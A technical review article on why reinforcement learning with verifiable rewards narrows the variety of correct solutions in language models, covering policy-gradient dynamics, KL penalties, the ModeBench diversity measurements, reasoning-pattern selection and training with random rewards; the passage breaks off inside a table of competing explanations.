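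They also claim that collapse doesn't depend on entropy bonuses or on the choice of algorithm. An entropy bonus doesn't change the reward's contribution to the update, which is what the equation describes, but it does change the policy's path by adding a term that pulls equally rewarded outputs back towards equal probability. Lochab and colleagues prove that reward plus a small entropy bonus is highest when the correct outputs share their probability equally. In a simulation, they found that such a bonus kept the correct outputs balanced but put more probability on wrong ones. The algorithm also matters, because some update rules, such as the natural policy gradient, leave the ratio between equally rewarded outputs unchanged.

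Under the plain policy gradient, a more probable correct solution pulls further ahead of a less probable one as long as the policy still makes mistakes, and nothing in the reward reverses this. This is a weaker claim than inevitability, but it is still important.

### Solutions too rare to sample

An exact gradient includes every solution's contribution, however small. In practice, training estimates the gradient from K rollouts per prompt, which usually miss any solution far less probable than 1/K. With eight rollouts, a solution of probability 0.001 appears in about one group in 125. If training visits a prompt eight times and draws 16 rollouts each time, it samples 128 rollouts for that prompt. A solution whose probability stays at 0.01 then has a 72% chance of appearing at least once, and one that stays at 0.001 has a 12% chance.

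The 1/K threshold isn't sharp, although Lochab and colleagues describe solutions with probabilities far below it as beyond recovery. When a rare solution does appear, it gets the same positive advantage as any other success in its group, so the average update over many hypothetical runs still matches the equation. But most of those runs don't reinforce the solution at all, and a few reinforce it substantially.

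They also argue that a solution the policy fails to sample must lose probability, because the softmax renormalises as other solutions rise. This holds only in the later part of training. A GRPO update in this setting doesn't change the logit of an unsampled output, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Whether its probability rises or falls therefore depends on the other logits. In the worked example, the most probable output is wrong, and lowering its logit leaves more probability for all the other outputs. The probability of a third correct solution, too rare to sample, would be about a quarter above its starting value by the time accuracy reached 62%. It would then fall, returning to its starting value shortly before 90% accuracy and reaching about a third of that value at 99%. So training does prune rare solutions, but mostly when it continues on prompts that the model already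 answers well.

Training on such prompts slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because a group of eight answers produces no update when all of them are correct. This happens in 43% of groups at 90% accuracy and 92% at 99% accuracy.

### Three correct tokens out of twenty

To observe the feedback directly, Lochab and colleagues built a toy policy that chooses one of 20 tokens, three of which are correct. Because the policy is a single softmax, they could calculate its exact distribution at every step. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each.

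| Starting ratio of the correct tokens | Which token came to dominate | Final entropy among correct tokens, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The most probable one, in all five runs | about 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The most probable one, in all five runs | about 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first token in three runs, each of the others in one | not given, but every run collapsed |

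The effective number of correct tokens fell from about 2.6 to 1.2 in the first row and from nearly 3 to 1.4 in the second. The total probability of a correct token stayed high in every case, so someone tracking only accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

The second row is the most informative because the leading token started only slightly ahead, at 1.5 to 1.2, and still finished ahead in all five runs. If sampling noise mostly decided the winner, the second token should have won at least once, although five runs can't rule out that it sometimes would.

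Even when the tokens start with equal probabilities, unequal counts in a batch are almost unavoidable, and with three tokens and eight correct samples an even split is impossible. Lochab and colleagues say that GRPO amplified whichever token was overrepresented in the first batch. Their reported results show only that the winning token varied from run to run, and later batches may have mattered just as much. Random drift among equally probable tokens, which is separate from the feedback, probably also contributed.

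Their formula for the feedback has the same form as the one by Sinha and colleagues. In each step, the expected change in the log-ratio is the product of the learning rate, K, the advantage of a correct sample, and the difference in probability. They conclude that the divergence speeds up as the gap widens. This treats the advantage as constant, but under GRPO a correct rollout's advantage falls to about 0.33 at 90% accuracy and 0.10 at 99%. The feedback should therefore fade as accuracy rises. The toy runs are consistent with this, since a policy can concentrate a great deal before the feedback weakens much.

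Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, a classic model in which someone draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. The comparison captures how being drawn makes an outcome more likely to be drawn again, but it understates the effect. In the standard urn, a colour's expected share after the next draw equals its current share, and the shares settle at some random mixture. In the softmax policy, a correct output's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the most probable one's share of the correct outputs grows on average, and it tends to take over.

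The toy experiment confirms the algebra under the same assumptions. It has one prompt, one decision and no shared parameters, so it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in a language model.

### From single outputs to strategies

The competition that matters in a language model is between strategies, each of which the model can word in many ways. Lochab and colleagues simplify this by letting each option in the softmax represent a cluster of outputs that share a strategy.

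Suppose strategy A has a probability of 0.2, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and strategy B has a probability of 0.1, all in one wording. If every complete output had its own logit, each wording of A would have a probability of 0.002, and its logit would rise fifty times more slowly than the logit of B's single wording. B would pull ahead despite starting with half as much probability. The output-by-output equation therefore favours strategies that the model already words consistently, which are not necessarily the most common ones.

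But a language model doesn't have a logit for every complete output. It picks tokens one at a time, and often an early token commits it to a strategy. If the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, "Pair" might lead to one method and "Using" to the formula. The softmax at that position then sets the probability of each strategy, and the equation applies if each token's probability is taken as the probability of the strategy it leads to. It is unclear how much of a real model's behaviour fits this picture, since in many solutions the model settles on a strategy gradually or changes it midway.

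A small experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that an outcome can have an early advantage because there are more ways to reach it. They trained a policy to move across a grid towards either of two end points with equal reward. One end point had 35 paths to it and the other had 7, so a policy that tried all paths equally often would reach the first five times as often. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both end points early in training, but the one with more paths eventually made up nearly 100% of samples. Lack of exploration can't explain this, since the policy had already found the other end point. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often its end point occurred in the group, a method they call IPS-GRPO, the policy kept reaching both.

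By analogy, a strategy may have a large total probability just because the model can express it in many ways, even if it is otherwise no better or more natural.

### Measuring modes with a verifier

Testing this in language models requires a way to tell when two correct answers count as different. A second model can judge that, but it takes extra compute and makes errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second model by using a benchmark called ModeBench, in which the program that checks an answer also identifies its solution mode. ModeBench has five domains, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems at every difficulty level.

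| Domain | Task | Two correct answers differ if they have different | Known modes per test problem, on average (easiest level) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph | Fill in missing colours so that no connected points match | colourings | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | structures of the calculation | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a proper divisor of each of four numbers | sets of returned divisors | 229 |
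| MathIR | Choose a sequence of operations that solves an equation | intermediate equations | 5.0 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutrition limits | sets of ingredients | 18.2 |

One Countdown problem is to make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 are both correct and count as two modes. Reordering the sum doesn't create a third mode, because the program normalises the order first.

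Counting the distinct correct answers among a fixed number of samples would mix up variety with accuracy, since a model that is right more often has more chances to show different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead report pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD. If q(c) is the share of correct answers that belong to mode c, then

PCMD = 1 − Σ q(c)²

This is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers represent different modes. It is 0 if all correct answers share one mode, 0.5 if they split evenly between two, and close to 1 if they spread over very many. In the worked example with outputs A and B, PCMD starts at 0.44, drops to 0.28 when accuracy reaches 90% and to 0.12 when it reaches 99%. The effective number of modes is 1/(1 − PCMD), which for these values is 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1. (It gives more weight to common modes than the effective number based on entropy, so the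 two aren't interchangeable.)

### What training did to the modes

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained three small open models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, for eight passes over the easiest problems. They used 16 rollouts per prompt and repeated the runs with five seeds. For the largest, Qwen2.5-3B, they compared PCMD before and after training with three objectives on all five domains. The objectives were GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are scarce. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

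Python had the most striking drop. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22, even though these problems have over two hundred known modes on average.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both reduced the number of modes beyond the first found in eight samples across the three models. That number fell by about 98% to 99% for the 0.5B model and by 42% to 72% for the two larger ones. PCMD, which doesn't depend on accuracy in the same way, fell by about 99% for the 0.5B model and by 51% to 65% for the larger two. In PantryPlan, Dr. GRPO reduced the 0.5B model's PCMD from 0.91, equivalent to about 11 equally common modes, to 0.000.

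These comparisons may be flawed because PCMD requires at least two correct answers to a problem. Training changes which problems qualify, and d'Aliberti and colleagues usually average each model over its own qualifying set. A model that newly solves some hard problems, each in only one way, would then look less diverse even if it had lost nothing. For Graph and PantryPlan, they addressed this by drawing 64 fresh answers per problem and comparing only problems with enough correct answers both before and after training. Dr. GRPO still lowered PCMD in all 30 comparisons, covering every model and seed, so the loss is real in at least these two domains.

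The figures for the smallest model need caution for a different reason. In Python, its eight answers to a problem were almost all different strings before training. Later in training, all five Dr. GRPO runs gave the same string eight times out of eight on every problem, and they still did at the end. Averaged over the whole run, only 1.5% of training groups contained both correct and incorrect answers. Competition among correct solutions may have contributed, but the policy lost nearly all its randomness, including variety in its mistakes and wording, which is a broader failure. The results for the larger models are a better guide to what ordinary training does.

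Even those results show much more narrowing than Yu and colleagues measured on mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5 models of 3B and 7B kept more than four fifths of their effective solution modes after training. The measures and tasks differ. ModeBench requires a bare answer with no reasoning (just six binary digits in PantryPlan), and training makes eight passes over the same few hundred problems. Such short answers come close to the single softmax in the theory, so ModeBench is a good test of the mechanism but a poor basis for estimating how much training would narrow long chains of reasoning.

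The benchmark measured this concentration only on test problems that the model never saw in training. The theory can't explain how it got there, because it gives each prompt a separate softmax, so training on one problem would have no effect on another. The concentration must have spread through the shared parameters. The model seems to have learned general preferences, such as a particular way to fill in colours, and not just a favourite answer to each training problem.

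PCMD measures how concentrated the correct answers are, regardless of which mode is most common, so it can't show whether those habits were already the most common ones in the base model. d'Aliberti and colleagues explain the concentration by the same feedback as the two theoretical papers, and the pattern is consistent with that explanation. A direct test would record each problem's most common mode before training and count how often it is still the most common afterwards, as Lochab and colleagues could do with their 20 tokens.

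### Frontier models

Large commercial and open models show very little variety on the same benchmark. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected eight answers per problem on the three easiest levels from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, with an average PCMD of 0.23. The most diverse model with under 2 billion parameters reached 0.57, though it answered only 27.3% of its prompts. None of the seven frontier models reached 1.5 effective modes, and all became less diverse from the first level to the third, while their accuracy stayed almost perfect.

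Sampling more answers added little variety. On the third level of Graph, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but eight answers to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. With 512 answers per problem, its answers covered only one to four of the several hundred modes on the Python problems. A higher sampling temperature could produce more modes but sometimes reduced accuracy.

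These figures don't establish that the frontier models went through the same process as the small models. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the frontier models only as finished products and did not compare them with their own base models, so the concentration could have come from pretraining, training on example answers, preference training or reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Comparing them with the small models doesn't identify the source either, because the two groups differ in size, data and accuracy as well as in training method. However, different models settled on different answers, and combining the answers of two models covered more modes than either model reached alone. The concentration therefore can't come entirely from the problems themselves, as it might if each problem had one obvious solution that any capable model would produce most often.

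## When a better success rate overrides a head start

A common solution pulls ahead of an equally good rival because the plain policy gradient multiplies each output's advantage by its probability. The natural policy gradient drops that factor. Each logit then changes in proportion to the advantage alone, and since both advantages subtract the same average reward, the log-ratio of two outputs follows

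d/dt log(p(A) / p(B)) = R(A) − R(B)

If A and B earn the same reward, the right-hand side is zero and their ratio never changes. The rule in the abstract by Sinha and colleagues is correct here, although it fails for the plain gradient.

In the earlier worked example, A starts with a probability of 0.2, B with 0.1 and a wrong output with 0.7. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the natural gradient has raised A to 0.66 and B to 0.33, which keeps their original 2:1 ratio. The plain gradient has raised A to 0.92 and lowered B to 0.07. Real training follows neither rule exactly, because optimisers rescale the gradient and all outputs share parameters. Still, the comparison shows that the reward alone doesn't produce the collapse.

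### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty leads to the same preserved ratio by another route. The objective is now the average reward minus β times the divergence from the base model, where β is the penalty coefficient. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the policy that maximises it. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't help, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every output y, with π₀ for the base model. Solving for π gives

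π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the base model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Z cancels when two outputs are compared, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out:

log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(π₀(A) / π₀(B)) + (R(A) − R(B))/β

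Two correct outputs keep exactly the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. With right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, almost no probability remains on wrong outputs, and the best policy is practically what one would get by sampling from the base model and throwing away every wrong answer. (Exact natural-gradient training passes through these same policies. After training time t, it has reached the optimum for β = 1/t.)

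With no penalty, every split of probability between the correct outputs is equally good, but with any positive penalty coefficient β, the base model's split is best.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the base model could produce keeps a non-zero probability. That guarantee is very weak, because a non-zero probability can still be too small for the output ever to be sampled. With β = 0.001, a value within the usual range, an output whose reward is 0.1 lower than a rival's becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times less likely relative to that rival.

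### How large a gap in success is enough

The log-ratio formula implies that B overtakes the initially more common A if B's reward is higher by more than β times the logarithm of A's head start. For β = 0.001 and a head start of 1000:1, the required advantage is 0.001 × 6.9, or about 0.7 percentage points.

| β | Gap needed against 10:1 | Against 1000:1 | Against 1,000,000:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
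| 0.001 | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.01 | 2.3 points | 6.9 points | 14 points |
| 0.04 | 9.2 points | 28 points | 55 points |
| 0.1 | 23 points | 69 points | impossible |

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two options. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β ≈ 0.132, and the computed optimum did favour the more likely option at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward option at β = 0.10.

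A single answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so a gap of 0.7 points can only be a gap between success rates. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the formula to reasoning patterns, which are ways of going about a problem, such as verifying each step or verifying only at the end. In their model, a policy first chooses a pattern and then produces an answer, and each pattern has a success rate that training doesn't change. With s(r) for the success rate of pattern r, the best policy is

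π*(r) = π₀(r) exp(s(r)/β) / Z

As β approaches zero, the probability of the pattern with the highest success rate approaches one, however rarely the base model used that pattern, as long as it used it at all.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that success rates are fixed. If training could also correct the answers within each pattern, the best policy would again be the base model with its wrong outputs removed. Each pattern would then keep its share of the base model's correct outputs, which is proportional to π₀(r) × s(r). With a head start of 1000:1 and success rates of 50.0% for the common pattern and 50.7% for the rare one, the rare pattern overtakes the common one at β = 0.001 if success rates are fixed, but the common pattern still leads by 986 to 1 if answers can be corrected. This is because removing the common pattern's mistakes incurs a smaller penalty than switching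 to another pattern.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that learning which pattern to use is much easier than learning to carry it out better. That is plausible for a small model near the limit of its ability. Most training probably falls between the two cases, so overturning such a head start will usually take more than the minimum of 0.7 points.

### The worse pattern can gain first

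The formula for the best policy doesn't say how long training takes to reach it. Chen and colleagues study the path with the plain policy gradient, no KL penalty and fixed success rates. The logit of each pattern changes at the rate

π(r) × (s(r) − accuracy)

where accuracy is the average success rate over all patterns at that moment. A pattern gains while it does better than the policy's current average, and it gains faster if it is common.

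Suppose a base model uses a common pattern in 60% of its attempts and succeeds in 50% of those. It uses a rare pattern in 5% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those. In the remaining 35%, it uses a poor pattern that succeeds 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.035 = 0.375.

| Pattern | Probability | Success rate | Success rate minus accuracy | First logit update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
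| Common | 0.60 | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.075 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.8 | +0.425 | +0.021 |
| Poor | 0.35 | 0.1 | −0.275 | −0.096 |

The rare pattern has more than three times the advantage of the common one, but the policy uses it a twelfth as often, so the common pattern's logit rises more than three times as fast. That logit keeps rising until accuracy passes 0.5, then falls because the common pattern is now worse than average.

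Solving the equations numerically for this example gives the following path:

| Time | Accuracy | Common | Rare | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.5% | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| 20 | 48% | 87% | 5% | 8% |
| 40 | 50% | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| 60 | 52% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 85 | 63% | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| 110 | 77% | 9% | 90% | 1% |

The common pattern's lead over the rare one grows from 12:1 to about 18:1 and doesn't fall back to 12:1 until around time 50, but the rare pattern eventually overtakes it. Someone who stopped the run at time 40 would see that accuracy had risen and the common pattern had become much more common, and might conclude that training only amplifies what the base model already favoured.

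Under the natural gradient, only the gap in success rates matters, so the rare pattern would gain on the common one from the first step. The common pattern's share would still rise for a while as the poor pattern's share fell.

### Two regimes and the entanglement stage

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of starting point. In the favourable one, the base model's accuracy exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best. Only the best pattern then has an above-average success rate, so only its logit rises. They prove that the share of all other patterns falls below any small ε within a time proportional to 1/ε.

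They describe such a base model as strong and say it must already choose the best pattern more often than the others, but the condition doesn't require that. If one pattern succeeds 90% of the time and the only alternative 10%, average accuracy is above 10% even if the model uses the better pattern once in a hundred attempts. Progress would be guaranteed but slow. The better pattern would need about 68 units of time to grow from 1% to half of all outputs, compared with about 8 if it started at 10%.

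In the unfavourable regime, which includes the worked example, the second-best pattern also has an above-average success rate. Training then reinforces both patterns, and the second-best one holds back the best one until accuracy rises above the second-best pattern's success rate. Chen and colleagues call this period the entanglement stage, and their theorem shows that it ends by a time T₀. T₀ depends on the ratio γ, which is the combined probability of all patterns except the second-best one, divided by the probability of the best one. In the example, γ = 0.40/0.05 = 8. T₀ grows roughly like γ raised to a multiple of γ, which is faster than exponential growth.

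Chen and colleagues infer from this that training can take prohibitively long when the best pattern is rare. But T₀ is an upper bound, so the stage could end much sooner. With the example's numbers, the steps of their proof give a T₀ of more than 10⁵⁰ units of time, while in the numerical solution the stage ends after about 40.

Rarity does slow training, but much less. Once the poor pattern is gone and only the other two remain, the time the better one needs to catch up is roughly inversely proportional to its share. It takes about 41 units from 5% and about 350 from 0.5%. These figures assume exact gradients. With a limited number of rollouts, the policy would often fail to sample a pattern at 0.5%, and catching up could take longer.

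Given the role of γ, one remedy is to train on example answers before reinforcement learning, which can raise the share of the best pattern. Chen and colleagues prove that in their model such training moves the pattern shares towards those in the examples. They also tried it on a small language model with a long-arithmetic task. Depending on the mix of examples they were trained on, some models moved to the best pattern quickly during reinforcement learning, while others struggled at first and got there later, as expected from the two regimes.

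### Which patterns spread in real models

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models move towards their more successful patterns by comparing models with and without RLVR on three kinds of task. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 5,000 steps on countdown, limited to addition and subtraction, and for 2,600 steps on long arithmetic, where the model evaluates a long expression with nested parentheses. For harder problems from the MATH dataset, they compared two existing 7B models.

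They sorted long-arithmetic answers by the number of lines of working. For the other tasks, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, read sample answers, proposed categories and assigned each answer to one. Countdown patterns included starting with the largest numbers and adjusting with smaller ones, and looking for a pair that gives the target directly. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave each model the beginning of an answer that followed the pattern and let the model finish it.

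| Task | Change in pattern use with RLVR (pattern 1 has the highest success rate) |
| --- | --- |
| Countdown | Pattern 4 falls sharply, and most answers move to pattern 1 |
| Long arithmetic | Nearly all answers move to pattern 1 (one or two lines of working) |
| Number theory (MATH) | Patterns 4, 5 and 6 become less common |
| Geometry (MATH) | Only pattern 1 becomes more common |

In every task, use shifted towards patterns with higher success rates. The success rate within each pattern stayed almost the same in some cases, most clearly in countdown, which gives some support to the assumption that these rates are fixed. Where they rose, the fixed-rate formula overstates how strongly training selects between patterns.

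The evidence is strongest for countdown and long arithmetic, where the same model is compared before and after training. For the MATH problems, the model without RLVR was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the model with RLVR came from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which trains raw base models. The RLVR model was therefore probably not trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and part of the difference may come from instruction tuning. Each MATH task also consists of 32 variants of a single problem. A comparison of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model QwQ-32B supports the same conclusion but uses only one question per task.

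The way Chen and colleagues measured success rates also has a weakness. The beginning of an answer contains calculations as well as a pattern, so a pattern may look successful because the answers that used it began with good calculations.

The experiments make it likely that a clear gap in success rates changes which patterns a model uses. They are a weaker test of whether success overrides a head start, because that requires the more successful pattern to have been less common before training. This seems to have been true in countdown, where training moved answers out of a pattern the model had relied on.

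### Two accounts that blame the objective

Two theoretical papers use the KL-penalised optimum to explain why training reduces diversity. This seems odd at first, because that optimum keeps the ratios between the probabilities of correct outputs unchanged.

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) name two biases. In their setup, a trainer samples outputs from the base model once, gives a reward of 1 to the correct ones it finds and 0 to every other output, and computes the best policy under the KL penalty. One of the biases, selection bias, means that a correct output with a higher prior probability is more likely to gain probability, because the trainer is more likely to find it.

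Reinforcement bias means that more probable correct outputs gain more, even if the trainer finds every correct output. Gai and colleagues prove that the gain is proportional to the prior probability. In the example with A at 0.2 and B at 0.1, training with a penalty of β = 0.5 raises A by 0.31 to 0.51 and B by 0.15 to 0.25. A gains twice as much as B, but it also started with twice as much, so reinforcement bias is another description of the preserved 2:1 ratio.

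Multiplying all the correct probabilities by the same factor can't reduce variety among correct outputs, even by the paper's own measure of diversity. That measure, called the normalised variance over correct outputs, equals PCMD with the sign reversed if each output counts as a separate mode, and it depends only on the ratios between the correct probabilities. Only selection bias changes those ratios. With a small β its effect is extreme, because training treats a correct output that was never sampled exactly like a wrong one. The effect is weaker in actual RLVR, which draws new samples throughout training and may find the missed solution later.

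(Gai and colleagues add that training flattens the distribution over wrong outputs, because it penalises the most probable errors most. That is true of the plain policy gradient. At the KL-penalised optimum, wrong outputs keep their ratios too.)

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse more directly to the objective. They argue that under the usual settings the best policy itself lacks variety, so even perfect training would produce a collapsed model. If rewards differ even slightly, a small β puts almost all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. If rewards are equal, the best policy never raises a rare correct answer relative to a common one, and lowering β doesn't help. In their simulation, a correct option that started out 15 times as likely as another correct option was still 15 times as likely after training.

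The disagreement with the preserved-ratio result is about the meaning of "collapse". GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, so a policy that keeps the base model's 15:1 ratio between correct outputs counts as collapsed. But that policy has lost none of the base model's variety among correct outputs. When rewards are equal, the objective preserves the base model's ratios, so if the base model spreads its correct answers evenly over fifty solutions, the best policy does too.

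### Why trained models miss the optimum

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments shows more concentration than the optimum allows. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, with a reward of 1 for both answers. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward came to produce only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, so a few must have settled on 2. At the optimum, both answers keep their original ratio, so 2 can never overtake 1. The target distribution therefore can't account for these runs, but feedback and sampling noise during training can. This also counts against the broader claim on the paper's project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), that the objective causes the loss of diversity regardless of the algorithm.

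The plain gradient makes it hard for the penalty to counteract the reward. At 99% accuracy in the worked example, the reward moves the log-ratio of A to B at about 0.009 per unit of time. A penalty with β = 0.001 moves it back at only 0.0003, while one with β = 0.04 would move it back at about 0.011, slightly faster than the reward moves it.

If B has already become very rare, the pull almost disappears, because the gradient multiplies the correction to B's logit by B's probability. Once that probability has fallen to 1 in 10,000, a penalty with β = 0.001 takes roughly 300,000 units of time to double it, while accuracy rises from 30% to 99% in about 60. So the optimum that preserves the ratio exists, but a run of normal length won't reach it.

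*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation based on the penalty in RLVR. The penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, which makes it a "reverse" KL divergence. Textbooks call fitting a distribution this way mode-seeking, because it tends to concentrate on some peaks of the target and ignore others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this description holds for inflexible distributions, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either direction of the divergence. A language model can represent a choice between 1 and 2, so inflexibility doesn't explain their runs. But Kruszewski and colleagues may still be right about training that stops before it reaches the target.

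Many implementations don't aim at this optimum. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training code estimates the penalty from samples. The average penalty depends on the policy through both the log-ratio for each output and which outputs the policy samples. GRPO adds the estimate directly to the training loss, where the gradient leaves out the second dependence, so it is biased and doesn't optimise the intended objective. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that this gradient may amount to a penalty with the "forward" divergence, which averages over the base model's outputs. The best policy for that penalty has a different formula, but equally rewarded outputs still keep the probability ratio they had in the base model.

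Shah and colleagues also analyse a simpler estimator, the plain log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. If it is placed in the loss and the policy learns from its own fresh samples, its gradient is zero on average, so it adds noise without holding the policy to the base model. If it is placed in the reward, it gives the correct gradient. In their runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the versions with correct gradients trained more stably and produced better models. Readers can therefore infer little from a reported value of β about how strongly a run held its policy to the base model unless the paper also states which estimator it used and whether it was applied in the loss or the reward.

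## What clipping and random rewards reveal about amplification

When the reward depends on correctness, it is hard to tell whether a common pattern grew because it was already common or because it led to correct answers. Random rewards make this easier. If a coin flip decides each rollout's reward, the reward carries no information about the output, so any pattern's growth must come from the base model, the training algorithm or chance.

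*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards penalise some rollouts as well as reinforcing others. If most rewarded outputs are correct, most penalised ones are too, so the correctness of the rewarded outputs can't explain why random rewards could help. The average advantage is zero for every output, and so is the average update, unless the algorithm treats upward and downward moves differently, as clipping does.

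### A limit that never binds on likely tokens

With the usual clipping limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 20% above its value when the batch was sampled, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. If the probability has instead fallen by 20%, only the upward push remains. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average within this range. Outside it, the remaining push moves the probability back towards its old value.

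Because the limit is a percentage, the range is much wider for likely tokens:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 (impossible to reach) |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

No probability can exceed 1, so a token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can never reach the upper limit. If random updates change its probability, clipping can only push it up, and only after a large fall. Clipping pushes a token at 0.02 back from both limits, and the token reaches the upper one after gaining just 0.004. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry gradually concentrates probability on outputs that were already probable, because each new batch starts from where the last one ended.

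The arithmetic shows the direction of clipping's effect but not its size. Clipping pushes up a token with probability 0.85 only if that probability first falls below 0.68 within a single batch, which should be rare with a small learning rate.

### Training on coin flips

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and changed only the rule for the reward. They drew 16 rollouts per problem, made eight updates on each batch and used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The model started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark and had gained this much after 300 training steps:

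| Which rollouts earn a reward of 1 | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only random rewards carry no information. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model often gives can still carry some, because that answer may be close to the right one and a rollout has to present its answer properly to match it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that random rewards depend on neither the verifier nor the output.

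When Shao and colleagues rewarded 70%, 30% or 0.1% of rollouts at random, accuracy rose by roughly 15 to 20 points in each case, though at different speeds. When they gave no rewards, accuracy did not change.

They traced much of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then predicts its output without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%.

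The gain from random rewards came mostly from the model switching from plain language to code. Over the first 150 steps, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0% on problems where the model made this switch. It fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, on problems where the model used code both before and after.

Code reasoning probably doesn't account for the whole 21.4-point gain, however. If the success rates with and without code had stayed fixed, raising the share of code from 65% to 95.6% would have added only about 10 points. Without any training, making the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points, so the habit does help this model, but not by enough to explain the full gain. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another useful behaviour that training brings out.

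### Models with a different prior

Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little or nothing from rewards unrelated to correctness, and some got worse. Clipping works the same way in every model, so Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model already tended to do before training. OLMo2-7B and the two instruction-tuned Llama models they checked never wrote code in their answers.

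Two other models wrote code very often but would have done better without it:

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

(Shao and colleagues also give 35.0% for the first model's accuracy without code, but only 28.0% fits its overall score of 49.4%.)

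True rewards made code less common in the answers of both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, while random rewards did not. For Qwen2.5-7B, problems where the model switched from code to plain language accounted for 93.9% of the accuracy gain, averaged over the rewards that changed its approach. So a common habit that lowered accuracy declined only when the reward favored answers without it.

### Three explanations

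Researchers have offered three main explanations for the gains from random rewards.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping amplifies a likely and useful pattern | Without clipping, the pattern stops growing and accuracy stops rising | Train with clipping switched off |
| The model retrieves memorised answers | Gains vanish on problems the model has never seen | Train and test on newly generated problems |
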